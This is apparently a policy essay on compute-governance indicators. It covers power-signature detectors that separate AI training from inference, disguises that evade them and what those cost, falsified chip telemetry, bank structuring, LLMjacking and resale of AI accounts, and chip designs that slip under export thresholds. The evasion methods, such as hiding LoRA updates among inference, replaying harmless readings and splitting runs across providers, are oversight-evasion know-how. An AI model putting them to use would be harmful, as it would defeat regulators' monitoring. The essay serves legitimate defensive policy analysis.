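Most of the useful signal changed slowly relative to the instrument's sampling rate. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced that rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 95%. An inspector could probably use much simpler equipment than theirs, although even the reduced rate is far faster than that of a building's meter.

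The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. They trained detectors on three of the disguises and tested them on the fourth. Detectors recognised the unfamiliar disguise at least 99% of the time in three of the four cases. The exception combined LoRA, a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters, with a large amount of inference around each update. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% because the detectors use averages over the whole five seconds, and the update was too brief to affect those averages much.

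Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that checks each recording for a single moment resembling an update. With it, detection rose to at least 98%. They set the rule's cut-off using only honest recordings, at a level that caused no new false alarms among these. On other honest recordings that they had set aside, the rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the detector.

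The rule shows how a monitor can respond once it knows why a disguise works. But the researchers designed it after seeing the disguise it was meant to catch, and no evader then had a chance to respond. By the standard of the June experiment, they completed only the monitor's half of a round. The 98% detection rate therefore applies to a disguise already seen, and an evader's next attempt might lower it again.

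There are other reasons to treat the numbers as preliminary. All the recordings come from one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four evasion strategies, and they don't claim that these cover all the possibilities. Their inference jobs only had the model read text, which is the first stage of answering a question. In the second stage, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip behaves differently. A real service runs both stages for many users at once and sits idle when there are no requests. The detector hasn't been tested on distinguishing training from that kind of workload. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, so others can use them to test better detectors and better disguises.

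### What a disguise costs

In 2024 Heim and colleagues guessed that disguising a job's power use would cost a substantial amount of efficiency. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the loss on four of their models, as the reduction in the number of tokens trained per second compared with ordinary training of the whole model:

| General kind of disguise | Training speed lost | Detection when held out |
|---|---|---|
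| Slowing the chip | 39–42% | At least 99% |
| Mixing training with inference | 48–56% | At least 99% |
| Breaking up the updates | 28–56% | At least 99% |
| LoRA hidden among inference | 34–69% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule |

A loss of 28% means that the same training takes 1.4 times as many chip-hours, and a loss of 69% means 3.3 times as many. At two dollars per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would then cost between $193 million and $453 million, instead of about $139 million. A start-up probably couldn't afford that, but a government that wanted the model badly enough could.

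The extra chip-hours also appear on the customer's bill. To finish in ninety days, the customer who needed 6,000 chips for open training would need between 8,300 and 19,500 for disguised training. Although the disguise makes the job's power readings look less suspicious, it makes the customer look larger in the provider's records. The customer could offset this by dividing the run among providers, but would then have to pay for both kinds of evasion and make them work together.

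The losses may overstate the burden on some evaders. In the disguises that relied on inference, the inference was a decoy whose output nobody used, but a company with real users could sell it. The company would still train more slowly, but it would earn money from the inference and have an honest answer when the provider asked what the cluster was for. The comparison is also somewhat artificial for the fourth disguise, which used LoRA. Undisguised LoRA is much faster than ordinary training, and it gives the developer less freedom because it leaves most of the model unchanged. An evader who needs to train a new model from scratch can't use it in this form.

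It is also unclear how the slowdown from disguising training changes with model size. For two of the disguises, the largest of the four models lost only about half as much speed as the smallest. Tests of four models on one chip can't establish a trend, and the largest model also had a different design from the others, with only part of it active at a time. If larger models do lose less speed, disguise would slow training least for the models that regulators worry about.

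### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect monitors to beat evaders in the long run. Inference needs only a forward pass, which computes the model's output. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. They argue that an evader can move the energy use around or train less, but can't reduce training's energy use per token to that of inference without giving up the parameter updates that make it training.

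The arithmetic is sound, but the monitor measures energy, not the number of tokens. A chip running at full power might process 9,000 tokens a second in inference and about 3,000 in training, and the meter would show the same reading for both. To use the factor of three, the monitor would need a trustworthy token count from another source, such as the amount of text going in and out of the data centre, and neither experiment had one.

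A customer who is disguising training can also choose how much power to draw. If they train at a third of full speed, or 1,000 tokens a second, the chip uses as much energy as it would running an ordinary service that handles 3,000 tokens a second and has spare capacity. Training that would have taken 90 days then takes 270. Concealing training this way therefore requires more time or more chips, but energy use doesn't reveal it.

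Training and inference often draw different amounts of power. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres in which inference used less. This is mostly because a model writing an answer token by token leaves the chip waiting for data from memory, though in some kinds of inference the chip doesn't wait. In a separate test on an H100, they ran 286 configurations of work other than training and measured the ratio of calculation to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range typical of training. They concluded that a fixed cut-off of this sort would not work and that a monitor has to follow the readings over time.

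Both detectors distinguish training from inference by the rhythm of training rather than by the total amount of energy used. In the practical version of their detector, Rahman and Tajdari withheld the absolute levels of power and memory from the second forest so that the detector would not become tied to particular chips, and so that an evader could not fool it just by matching another chip's consumption. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe can measure only a changing current, and their features ignore the absolute size of the signal.

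This affects how long the indicator might last. Physics fixes the minimum energy of a training run, but the rhythm exists because developers currently train in regular steps, each ending in a distinct update. Evaders can change the rhythm, with an overhead that the table above begins to measure. If developers adopted a smoother method for their own reasons, the rhythm could also change without evaders incurring any overhead. Rahman and Tajdari speculate that energy will become a more important feature as evaders learn to defeat the others. That seems right only if the monitor can also find out how many tokens the customer has processed.

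### Readings that the operator could falsify

The June experiment assumes that the chip's readings are true. They reach the monitor through software, and someone who controls that software can replace them with invented values or replay a recording of a harmless job. The customer then doesn't need to disguise the training and loses no training speed.

How serious this is depends on who the suspect is. If a cloud company suspects a customer, it may be able to collect the readings from its own machines at a level that the customer can't reach. If the suspect is the company that runs the data centre, or a government that protects it, the readings are of little use without special hardware. Rahman and Tajdari specify that the monitor must read the values through a path that the operator can't alter, the chip must sign them so that nobody can swap or replay them on the way, and the machine must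 prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program.

Existing chips fall short of this. The H100 counts its operations and its traffic with other chips, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and anyone with access to the chip's built-in software can reach them. The survey rates them as the weakest basis for monitoring a determined opponent. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. Nobody has built a working prototype of such on-chip monitoring. The survey cites an estimate that development would take eighteen months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it, which means the early 2030s at best.

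Additional meters can help in the meantime. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to an ordinary smart plug and compared its measurements with the chip's own during 49 jobs. In normal AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68–80 watts. With several of the disguises it used 180–230 watts, because the general-purpose processor was running the disguise. The chip's readings did not show this increase. An evader who has to keep both sets of readings looking normal has fewer options, although a test on one desktop is weak evidence about a building where thousands of machines share a supply.

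Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids the problem of false readings because the inspector owns it. The operator can change what it measures only by changing what the chip does. But the inspector needs access to the hardware, probably all the time. Nobody has worked out how many probes a large cluster would require, but it might be few, because a large training run occupies all its chips in much the same way. An inspector who attached probes to a small random selection of chips would have a good chance of detecting the run, provided that the operator could not find out which chips were probed and give them other work.

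## What criminal groups did about bank reporting rules and cloud account checks

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the disguises themselves. There is a record of what real offenders did in banking, where the United States has used the same published indicator for more than fifty years. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. Depositing that much cash is legal, but it serves as a proxy indicator because drug dealers and other criminals often take payment in cash and need to deposit it to make it look like ordinary income.

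### Thirteen years of weak enforcement

At first the rule barely worked, mostly because of banks and regulators. Egan and Heim, looking for lessons for compute providers, note that regulators did not enforce the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985 and that few banks complied. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, counts only seven institutions that had paid civil penalties by the end of 1984, totaling about $800,000. The Treasury had known since at least 1980 that bank examiners were missing serious violations, which were generally found through other investigations. GAO's *Federal Regulatory Agencies' Efforts To Ensure Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1985) found that the examining agencies gave priority to their main duties and had no detailed procedures for checking cash reports.

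Launderers did not need to disguise deposits at banks that filed no reports. The indicator had not eroded in those years because hardly anyone was using it.

The Treasury had one way to check on banks from outside. It compared the cash building up in each regional office of the Federal Reserve with the reports that local banks had filed (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Cash that a bank failed to report still turned up at the Federal Reserve. In 1982 this comparison pointed to Massachusetts, and the Justice Department began to investigate the state's banks.

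In February 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report $1.2 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks. It paid a record fine of $500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Capitol Hill Probers Still Zero in on Bank of Boston*. That was about 0.04% of the unreported sum, but other banks reacted at once. GAO's monthly figures show how quickly:

| Month | Cash reports received | Civil penalties imposed that month |
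|---|---|---|
| 1984 (monthly average) | 59,000 | – |
| January 1985 | 68,000 | None |
| March 1985 | 76,000 | None |
| April 1985 | 127,000 | None |
| June 1985 | 160,000 | $1.19 million |
| August 1985 | 184,000 | $2.25 million |
| December 1985 | 255,000 | $0.55 million |

GAO did not test whether enforcement caused the rise in reports, though Treasury and tax officials were sure it did. The timing supports them, since reports had roughly doubled by April, before the Treasury imposed any civil penalty that year. Publicity about one conviction therefore probably mattered more than the size of the fines. The Treasury opened 76 reviews of possible violations in 1985, most of them after banks came forward on their own.

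Later fines were larger. Crocker National Bank paid $2.25 million for failing to report 7,877 transactions, or about $286 per transaction, and Bank of America then paid $4.75 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*. By early 1986, the tax authority was receiving more than 270,000 reports a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986).

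The government could not keep up with the reports. The tax authority had set up its data centre in Detroit to process about 60,000 a month, and the backlog grew from 196,000 in January 1985 to 1.3 million in March 1986. That month, the database contained no cash reports received since October. The centre cleared the backlog in May. GAO found that investigators in Florida and California were using the reports against money launderers and drug traffickers. But the Treasury did not know how many prosecutions had relied on them, so nobody could tell whether the fourfold increase in reports had led to more convictions.

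### Structuring becomes a crime

Once banks began to file reports, their customers had a reason to avoid triggering them. Egan and Heim say that evasive behaviour increased after the Bank of Boston case, though they give no count. The usual method was structuring, which in this case meant making a series of cash transactions below $10,000 (Department of Justice 2018). Structuring requires little from the customer except time. Indicators this easy to evade are the most likely to erode, by the earlier calculation of when disguise is worthwhile.

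For a while it was unclear whether structuring was illegal. By 1986 one federal appeals court had upheld convictions for it, while two others had overturned convictions, ruling that the law allowed it. GAO pointed out that the same conduct could be a crime in one part of the country and lawful in another.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* shows that Congress made structuring an offence in its own right on 27 October 1986 and applied it to transactions completed more than three months later. Egan and Heim credit this to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but that law only widened the offence, for example to cover cash reports that businesses other than banks must file. The correct date changes the lesson for compute rules, because it means Congress closed the gap within two years of the first serious enforcement rather than leaving it open for three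 decades.

The offence covers anyone who splits transactions to evade the reporting rules, whether or not the money comes from crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

Purpose was difficult to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show the defendant knew both that the bank had a duty to report and that structuring was illegal. The Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a manual for prosecutors, says that prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had not collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, and that people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions. That September, Congress removed the requirement to prove this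 knowledge, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

### Evasion as a new indicator

The offence also gave banks something new to look for. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the reporting rules, requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it suspects that they were designed to evade those rules (*Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, 2005). A customer who stays below $10,000 to avoid a routine report may therefore prompt a more damaging one, in which the bank tells the authorities that it suspects a crime.

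Attempts to avoid a reporting rule can identify launderers better than the rule itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers who handle a lot of cash, and ten of them are launderers. At first, eight launderers and 100 lawful customers make deposits above $10,000, so about 7% of the customers the bank reports are launderers. The launderers then learn the rule, and only one of them still makes large deposits. If the lawful customers don't change their behavior, the share of launderers among reported customers falls to about 1%. But if seven launderers now make repeated deposits just below the threshold, and only 30 lawful customers do the same, about 19% of the customers who show the new pattern are launderers.

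Deposits just under $10,000 are a better sign of laundering than deposits above that amount, because few lawful customers have any reason to stop just short of it. Launderers can adapt again by making their deposits smaller and less regular, but they then need more time or more people to bank the same amount. Disguising training similarly increased the customer's bill in the power probe experiment.

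The 30 lawful customers are false positives. A shop that takes in about $9,000 a week and banks it every Friday leaves much the same record as a launderer dividing up a larger sum. The bank sees the amounts but not the customer's purpose, which determines whether the deposits are illegal. However, a builder who earns his cash honestly, pays his taxes and splits a deposit because he dislikes government forms is guilty, although he is hardly the kind of person Congress meant to catch.

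It is hard to say how many such people the rule has caught. The Metropolitan Corporate Counsel's *The Bank Secrecy Act* (2014), an article for company lawyers, warned small businesses that take in a lot of cash to be extra careful because the Justice Department was enforcing the law more aggressively. Lawyers who advise such businesses have an interest in emphasizing the risk, and the warning does not show how many people were caught. Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Sperrazza* (2016) defends the outcome of one case that combined structuring with tax evasion, but acknowledges concern about abuses in other cases and says that "structure" has proved difficult to define.

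A ban on splitting training runs would face the same difficulty. An AI company may have separate accounts because its departments have separate budgets, or use two providers because neither has enough chips. A provider would have to infer the reason for the split from the pattern of usage. It would also see only the usage on its own service, whereas banks all send their reports to the same government.

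Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers share information to find customers who split their work among several providers. They warn that US competition law might restrict this, although US authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to be a problem. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the entries their customer lists have in common without revealing the rest. It could show that a customer rents from both, but only if the customer used the same name at each.

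### A threshold that stayed still

The general threshold has stayed at $10,000, although American consumer prices have risen more than sevenfold since 1972. That sum was once unusual for a private person to hold in cash, but it may now be the price of a used car. Because of this drift, the rule catches more lawful customers each year.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the administration was moving towards relaxing the reporting requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). The Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both cash reports and suspicious activity reports, and might also consider how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). The Treasury does not appear to have changed the general threshold since.

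Near the Mexican border, by contrast, the reporting threshold has fallen sharply. Since early 2025 FinCEN has issued temporary orders to money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers, in certain ZIP codes. The latest order runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027 and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico. It requires reports on cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, which were previously exempt, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). FinCEN also encourages these businesses to report customers who appear to be structuring transactions to stay below $1,000.

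Each order lasts at most 180 days, so FinCEN has to decide regularly whether and where it still needs a lower threshold. This limits the burden on lawful customers elsewhere. But the order names the districts and dates it covers, so a cartel's cash courier can read it and go to a neighboring county.

### Lists of red flags and too many reports

Financial authorities also publish red flags that are harder to express as a number. They usually compile these lists by collecting cases and picking out what the offenders had in common. FATF based its 2020 list for digital currencies on more than a hundred case studies from its members. FinCEN has recently identified patterns of fraud against government health and benefit programmes, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director’s Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). Such lists describe offenders who were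 caught, so they may contain little about those who left different traces.

Lists of names go out of date fastest. In October 2025 FinCEN barred the Huione Group, which it held responsible for laundering at least $4 billion, from the American financial system. Successor companies then tried to get around the ban, and FinCEN took further action in June 2026. During those eight months, a bank that checked only for the original name could have missed a successor. Export controls that name individual companies have the same weakness.

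Much less is known about how often red flags lead to a conviction. In 1986 investigators in California told GAO that some of the analyses customs officials prepared from the reports were significant and helpful, but most were of limited value. Forty years later FinCEN is still trying to reduce the number of low-value reports. It published guidance on suspicious activity reports in October 2025, and in April 2026 it proposed to judge banks more by whether their programmes work than by whether they follow procedure. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), FinCEN accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

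Banks file low-value reports partly because they fear fines. In the economist Előd Takáts's model of this "crying wolf" problem, a bank pays a fine if it fails to report a launderer but loses almost nothing by reporting an innocent customer, so a higher fine makes it report people it hardly suspects. Beyond a certain point, the extra reports make the useful ones hard to find.

The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers. It gives 20 of them a 50% chance of being launderers, 500 a 1% chance and everyone else a 0.02% chance, and these estimates are correct, so there are about 17 launderers in all. A report costs the bank $100, and the authority eventually finds and fines it for every launderer it did not report. The bank therefore reports a customer whenever the chance multiplied by the fine exceeds $100. The authority has enough staff to investigate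 20 reports and picks them at random:

| Fine per missed launderer | Customers reported | Launderers among them | Launderers the authority can expect to catch from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 520 | 15 | 0.6 |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 17 | 0.03 |

The bank's information and the launderers' behavior are the same in every row, so the erosion comes entirely from those doing the monitoring. It would disappear if the bank told the authority how strongly it suspected each customer, because the authority could then start with the 20 the bank suspected most. Takáts suggests lowering fines and charging the bank a fee for each report, which would give it a reason to hold back its weakest reports.

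The law had always required banks to report large transactions, suspicious or not, so the flood of cash reports in 1985 is not quite an example. It still shows how quickly a frightened industry can overwhelm an office built for a quarter of the volume. The November rule is less likely to overwhelm BIS, because few data centres have many customers above the limit.

### Stolen accounts and resold access

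The evidence on AI services is much newer and comes mostly from security companies, which earn money from the problems they describe. *Cloud Service Hijacking*, last updated in 2025 by Red Canary, a company that sells threat detection, describes "LLMjacking". Intruders obtain the login details of a company's cloud account, often from brokers, and use the account to run large language models. Some sell this access while the account's owner pays the bill. They may use several accounts so that their customers can carry on when a provider closes one.

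Red Canary gives no figures for how often this happens. Its advice shows that an indicator's value depends on the account. If a company doesn't use AI models, any request to one is a reliable warning sign with few false positives. If the company uses them every day, defenders have to tell the intruder's requests apart from the company's own, which Red Canary calls incredibly difficult in practice. Red Canary also recommends watching for long-lived login keys, which intruders prefer because they keep working. Intruders use these keys for convenience, so they could give them up more easily than they could give up using the model.

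Other groups create new accounts in bulk. Okta, which sells login and identity systems, studied sign-ups at an AI video service that offered free trials. It counted more than 105,000 suspected automated sign-up attempts between June 2023 and July 2026, from 251 internet addresses, or about 418 per address. Many of the attempts used disposable email addresses. Okta thought it highly probable that some came from users in China getting around regional restrictions, and that others involved invented identities.

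These are attempts, and Okta does not say how many produced a working account. It also doesn't report the number of legitimate sign-ups, so readers can't calculate a false-alarm rate. Many legitimate sign-ups can come through one address, such as that of an office or a university.

The count of 105,000 includes only attempts that looked automated. Okta notes that operators of automated accounts can route their traffic through ordinary household connections, which have little history of abuse and which a service can't safely block. If an operator did this well, with one plausible sign-up per household, those sign-ups would probably not be counted. Bank records similarly fail to distinguish a launderer whose deposits look ordinary from other customers.

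Okta also looked at how the accounts are used afterwards. One reseller advertised that it collected accounts with introductory credits, passed its customers' requests through them, and charged 5–15% of the official price. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. A second service, which claimed to use credits meant for start-ups, had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta found more than half a dozen such advertisements and believes they are a fraction of the market. Chinese-language services are apparently more numerous and much larger.

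Resale defeats an identity check without a forged document. The AI company may know who opened the account, but the requests come from people it has never dealt with. A limit on requests per account doesn't help much if the reseller spreads them over a pool of accounts, just as structuring splits cash into deposits below the reporting threshold. The reseller's customers also take a risk, because the reseller can read everything that passes through and may keep or sell it.

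Free credits are small by the standards of AI training. Amazon offered new customers $100 in credit and another $100 for completing certain tasks. At two dollars per chip-hour, $100 buys 50 chip-hours, so running 6,000 chips for ninety days would take about 260,000 such credits. Even Google's largest credit for start-ups, $350,000, would cover only about 81 chips for that long. Free credits are therefore mainly a problem for rules about who may use finished models and for what. A stolen account at a large company could have a much higher spending limit, but neither Red Canary nor Okta describes anyone using one to train a large model.

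### Identity documents and live photographs

AI companies have responded by asking for evidence that is harder to fake. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would require some new users to show a government identity document and take a live photograph of themselves, according to Okta. Email addresses are free, and one person can create thousands. If the new check works, each account needs a document and a matching face, so anyone disguising their identity has to repeat the effort for every account. Lawful users also have to provide far more personal information than an email address.

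Anthropic had earlier built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, as part of tracking resellers that serve the Chinese market. Okta reports that the company planned to remove the system because it had developed other detection methods. A time zone alone is as weak a sign as a network address, for the same reasons.

It is still uncertain how much the document checks help. A live photograph should make it harder to use forged documents of the kind already advertised in 2024, but a reseller may pay real people to pass the check and hand over their accounts. Okta found one seller who offered a ready-made account for $40 and claimed it would last longer than a stolen one. The seller had a history of cheating customers, so the price is weak evidence of what a working account costs.

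Okta recommends passkeys, login credentials tied to a physical device, which it says would make mass sign-ups too expensive. It has not yet seen a passkey in any of the fraud campaigns it tracks. This is weak evidence that passkeys would still prevent mass sign-ups once many services required them, because Okta sells passkey support and fraudsters don't need passkeys while most services accept an email address.

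An account's age is another sign that is easy to check and slow to fake, which is presumably why the Treasury is considering it for banks. Okta lists "aging accounts to appear legitimate" among the reasons attackers already create fake accounts. A provider that relaxed its checks on customers after two years would need to know what they had done in that time, because an attacker could open an account and leave it idle for two years.

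## What companies did about published chip export limits

Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, responded to US export limits by designing chips that fell just below the published figures. It did this mostly in the open, unlike launderers and account resellers, who hide what they do.

Those figures are proxy indicators. The US government wants to keep China from using American chips for weapons, espionage and the most advanced AI, but it cannot know how a Chinese buyer will use a chip. So since October 2022 it has restricted exports based on how powerful the chip is and, increasingly, on who will own or use it.

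Companies have responded by lawfully redesigning chips, by using gaps in the rules and, according to prosecutors, by concealment, which involves falsifying records. A regulator can find out about the first two from honest records, because a redesigned chip has an accurate data sheet and a company that uses a gap by renting chips abroad may sign the contract in its own name.

### Slower connections

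The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, which is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The second was a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. BIS included connection speed because it affects how well many chips can train a model together.

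Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its processing performance is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits.

In November 2022, a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which did the same arithmetic as the A100 but had slower connections, at 400 gigabytes a second. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) did not send BIS its comments on the rule until January. Nvidia then made a version of the A100's successor, the H100, with connections slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it in China as the H800.

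A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both arithmetic speed and connection speed, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either one. It slowed the connections because that affected its customers much less than slower arithmetic would have.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months, according to its December 2024 technical report. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Working around the limit this way took skill and effort, and it might be harder on a cluster of 30,000 chips. But the limit didn't stop DeepSeek from training a model that competed with leading American ones.

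### Total processing performance and density

BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and put two measures in its place:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

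The factor of 2 counts both steps of a multiply-accumulate operation, which is one multiplication followed by one addition. Nvidia's published speeds already count both, so the A100's TPP is still 4,992. The rule includes density because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from more small chips, each with a low TPP.

Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS also created a lower band for chips just below the restricted threshold, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Sellers of these chips could use an exception to the licence requirement after notifying BIS. The band started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

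The next month, the press reported on another Nvidia chip for China, the H20. The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of its arithmetic capacity switched off. The figures below use Nvidia's specifications for the older chips and press-reported specifications for the H20.

| | A100 | A800 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 400 | 900 |
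| Area (square millimetres) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Over the October 2022 limits? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over the October 2023 licence limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| In the October 2023 notification band? | – | – | – | No |

The H20's TPP is 32 points, or just over 1%, below the 2,400 at which the notification band begins. Its density is low because Nvidia switched off capacity without making the chip smaller. Since BIS no longer tested connection speed, Nvidia could give the H20 connections more than twice as fast as the H800's.

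The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so a training run limited by arithmetic would need almost seven times as many H20s as H100s. Memory speed often matters more for answering users' questions, and the H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. If a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, serves a single user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for every token. Memory speed alone would then limit an H100 to about 48 tokens a second and an H20 to about 57. With many users at once, arithmetic matters more and the H100 is faster.

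BIS's new measures therefore tracked a chip's value for training fairly well but its value for inference badly. They eroded because Nvidia adapted by designing the chip to perform well in ways BIS did not measure, and because developers drifted toward doing more computation at inference, which made those strengths more valuable.

### Licences for the H20 and H200

The US government responded in April 2025 without changing the published limits. It told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would require a licence, as would exporting any other chip that matched its memory speed or connection speed. Nvidia warned investors that unsold stock and commitments could cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

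In a larger reversal, the Trump administration approved exports of certain advanced chips to customers in mainland China in December 2025, according to Mondaq (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into its rules in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, including the H20, the revision replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. The H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, nearly seven times that of the H20.

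The exporter has to certify that American customers have enough of the product and that making chips for China won't take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment against the capabilities described in the licence application, so BIS no longer has to rely on the maker's own figures. According to the Federal Register, the applicant must also list remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. BIS was therefore asking about rented access ten months before its November rule.

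In late November 2026, Katten still described a limited route for exporting lower-performance chips to China and Macau, with BIS deciding case by case. For other advanced chips, BIS presumes it will refuse a direct sale to a company headquartered in a restricted country. Both the H20 and H200 therefore need a licence for China, which BIS may grant.

### Renting instead of buying

The rental gap was older than the chip limits. BIS issued advice exempting rented computing in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Few people then would have thought of rented computing as a substitute for a restricted chip.

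A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how using computing power abroad became a way around the limits for Chinese companies after October 2022. Tom's Hardware mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, preferred to train models in Southeast Asia to get around the restrictions. It also reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, was apparently trying to rent computing power in Europe.

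BIS had been stricter about purchases. Since November 2023, it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May 2026 guidance that this requirement still applied. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore need a licence to buy 1,000 chips, but apparently not to rent 1,000 identical chips in Malaysia.

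The indicator, where the company receiving the chips was headquartered, remained accurate but became less useful because companies no longer had to receive chips to use them.

### The text of the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The control extends licensing from chips that barred companies buy to chips they use in other companies' data centres.

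The limit of 12 million units applies to the combined TPP of the chips that barred companies can use. The National Law Review calculates how much hardware that is:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Unlike a limit on the number of chips, this one doesn't become looser when newer chips do more arithmetic. But it ignores memory bandwidth, the same flaw that Nvidia exploited with the H20. The H100 and H200 count the same, although the H200 reads from memory more than 40% faster, so a barred company that rents H200s can get considerably more inference for the same TPP.

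A licence requirement can also arise after the chips have arrived. Suppose a data centre in Poland lawfully buys 2,000 H100s for local customers, then one customer leaves and a company from Beijing starts using 800 of the chips in its place. No hardware has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and the owner or operator of the data centre needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the requirement applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original export.

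The rule covers intermediaries that train models for a barred company, help with the training, or merely supply that company with models. An operator may therefore have to ask its customers about their own customers, which existing contracts may give it no right to do.

BIS makes suppliers ask who owns and controls a data centre's customers partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", a phrase the National Law Review quotes. These checks are slightly broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A spin-off based in Singapore with a large Chinese minority shareholder would show up in the checks but might not need a licence. The National Law Review also explains that a supplier shipping without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

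Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add up the computing it provides to separate barred companies. If three Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in one data centre, each has about 4.7 million units, which is far below the limit, but together they have 14.2 million, which is over it. Data centres that already provide barred companies with a "significant volume" of computing must have a licence by 17 February 2027, but the provision doesn't define that volume.

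The exemption for recommender systems is also uncertain. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict it by giving operators who serve such systems ninety days before they need a licence.

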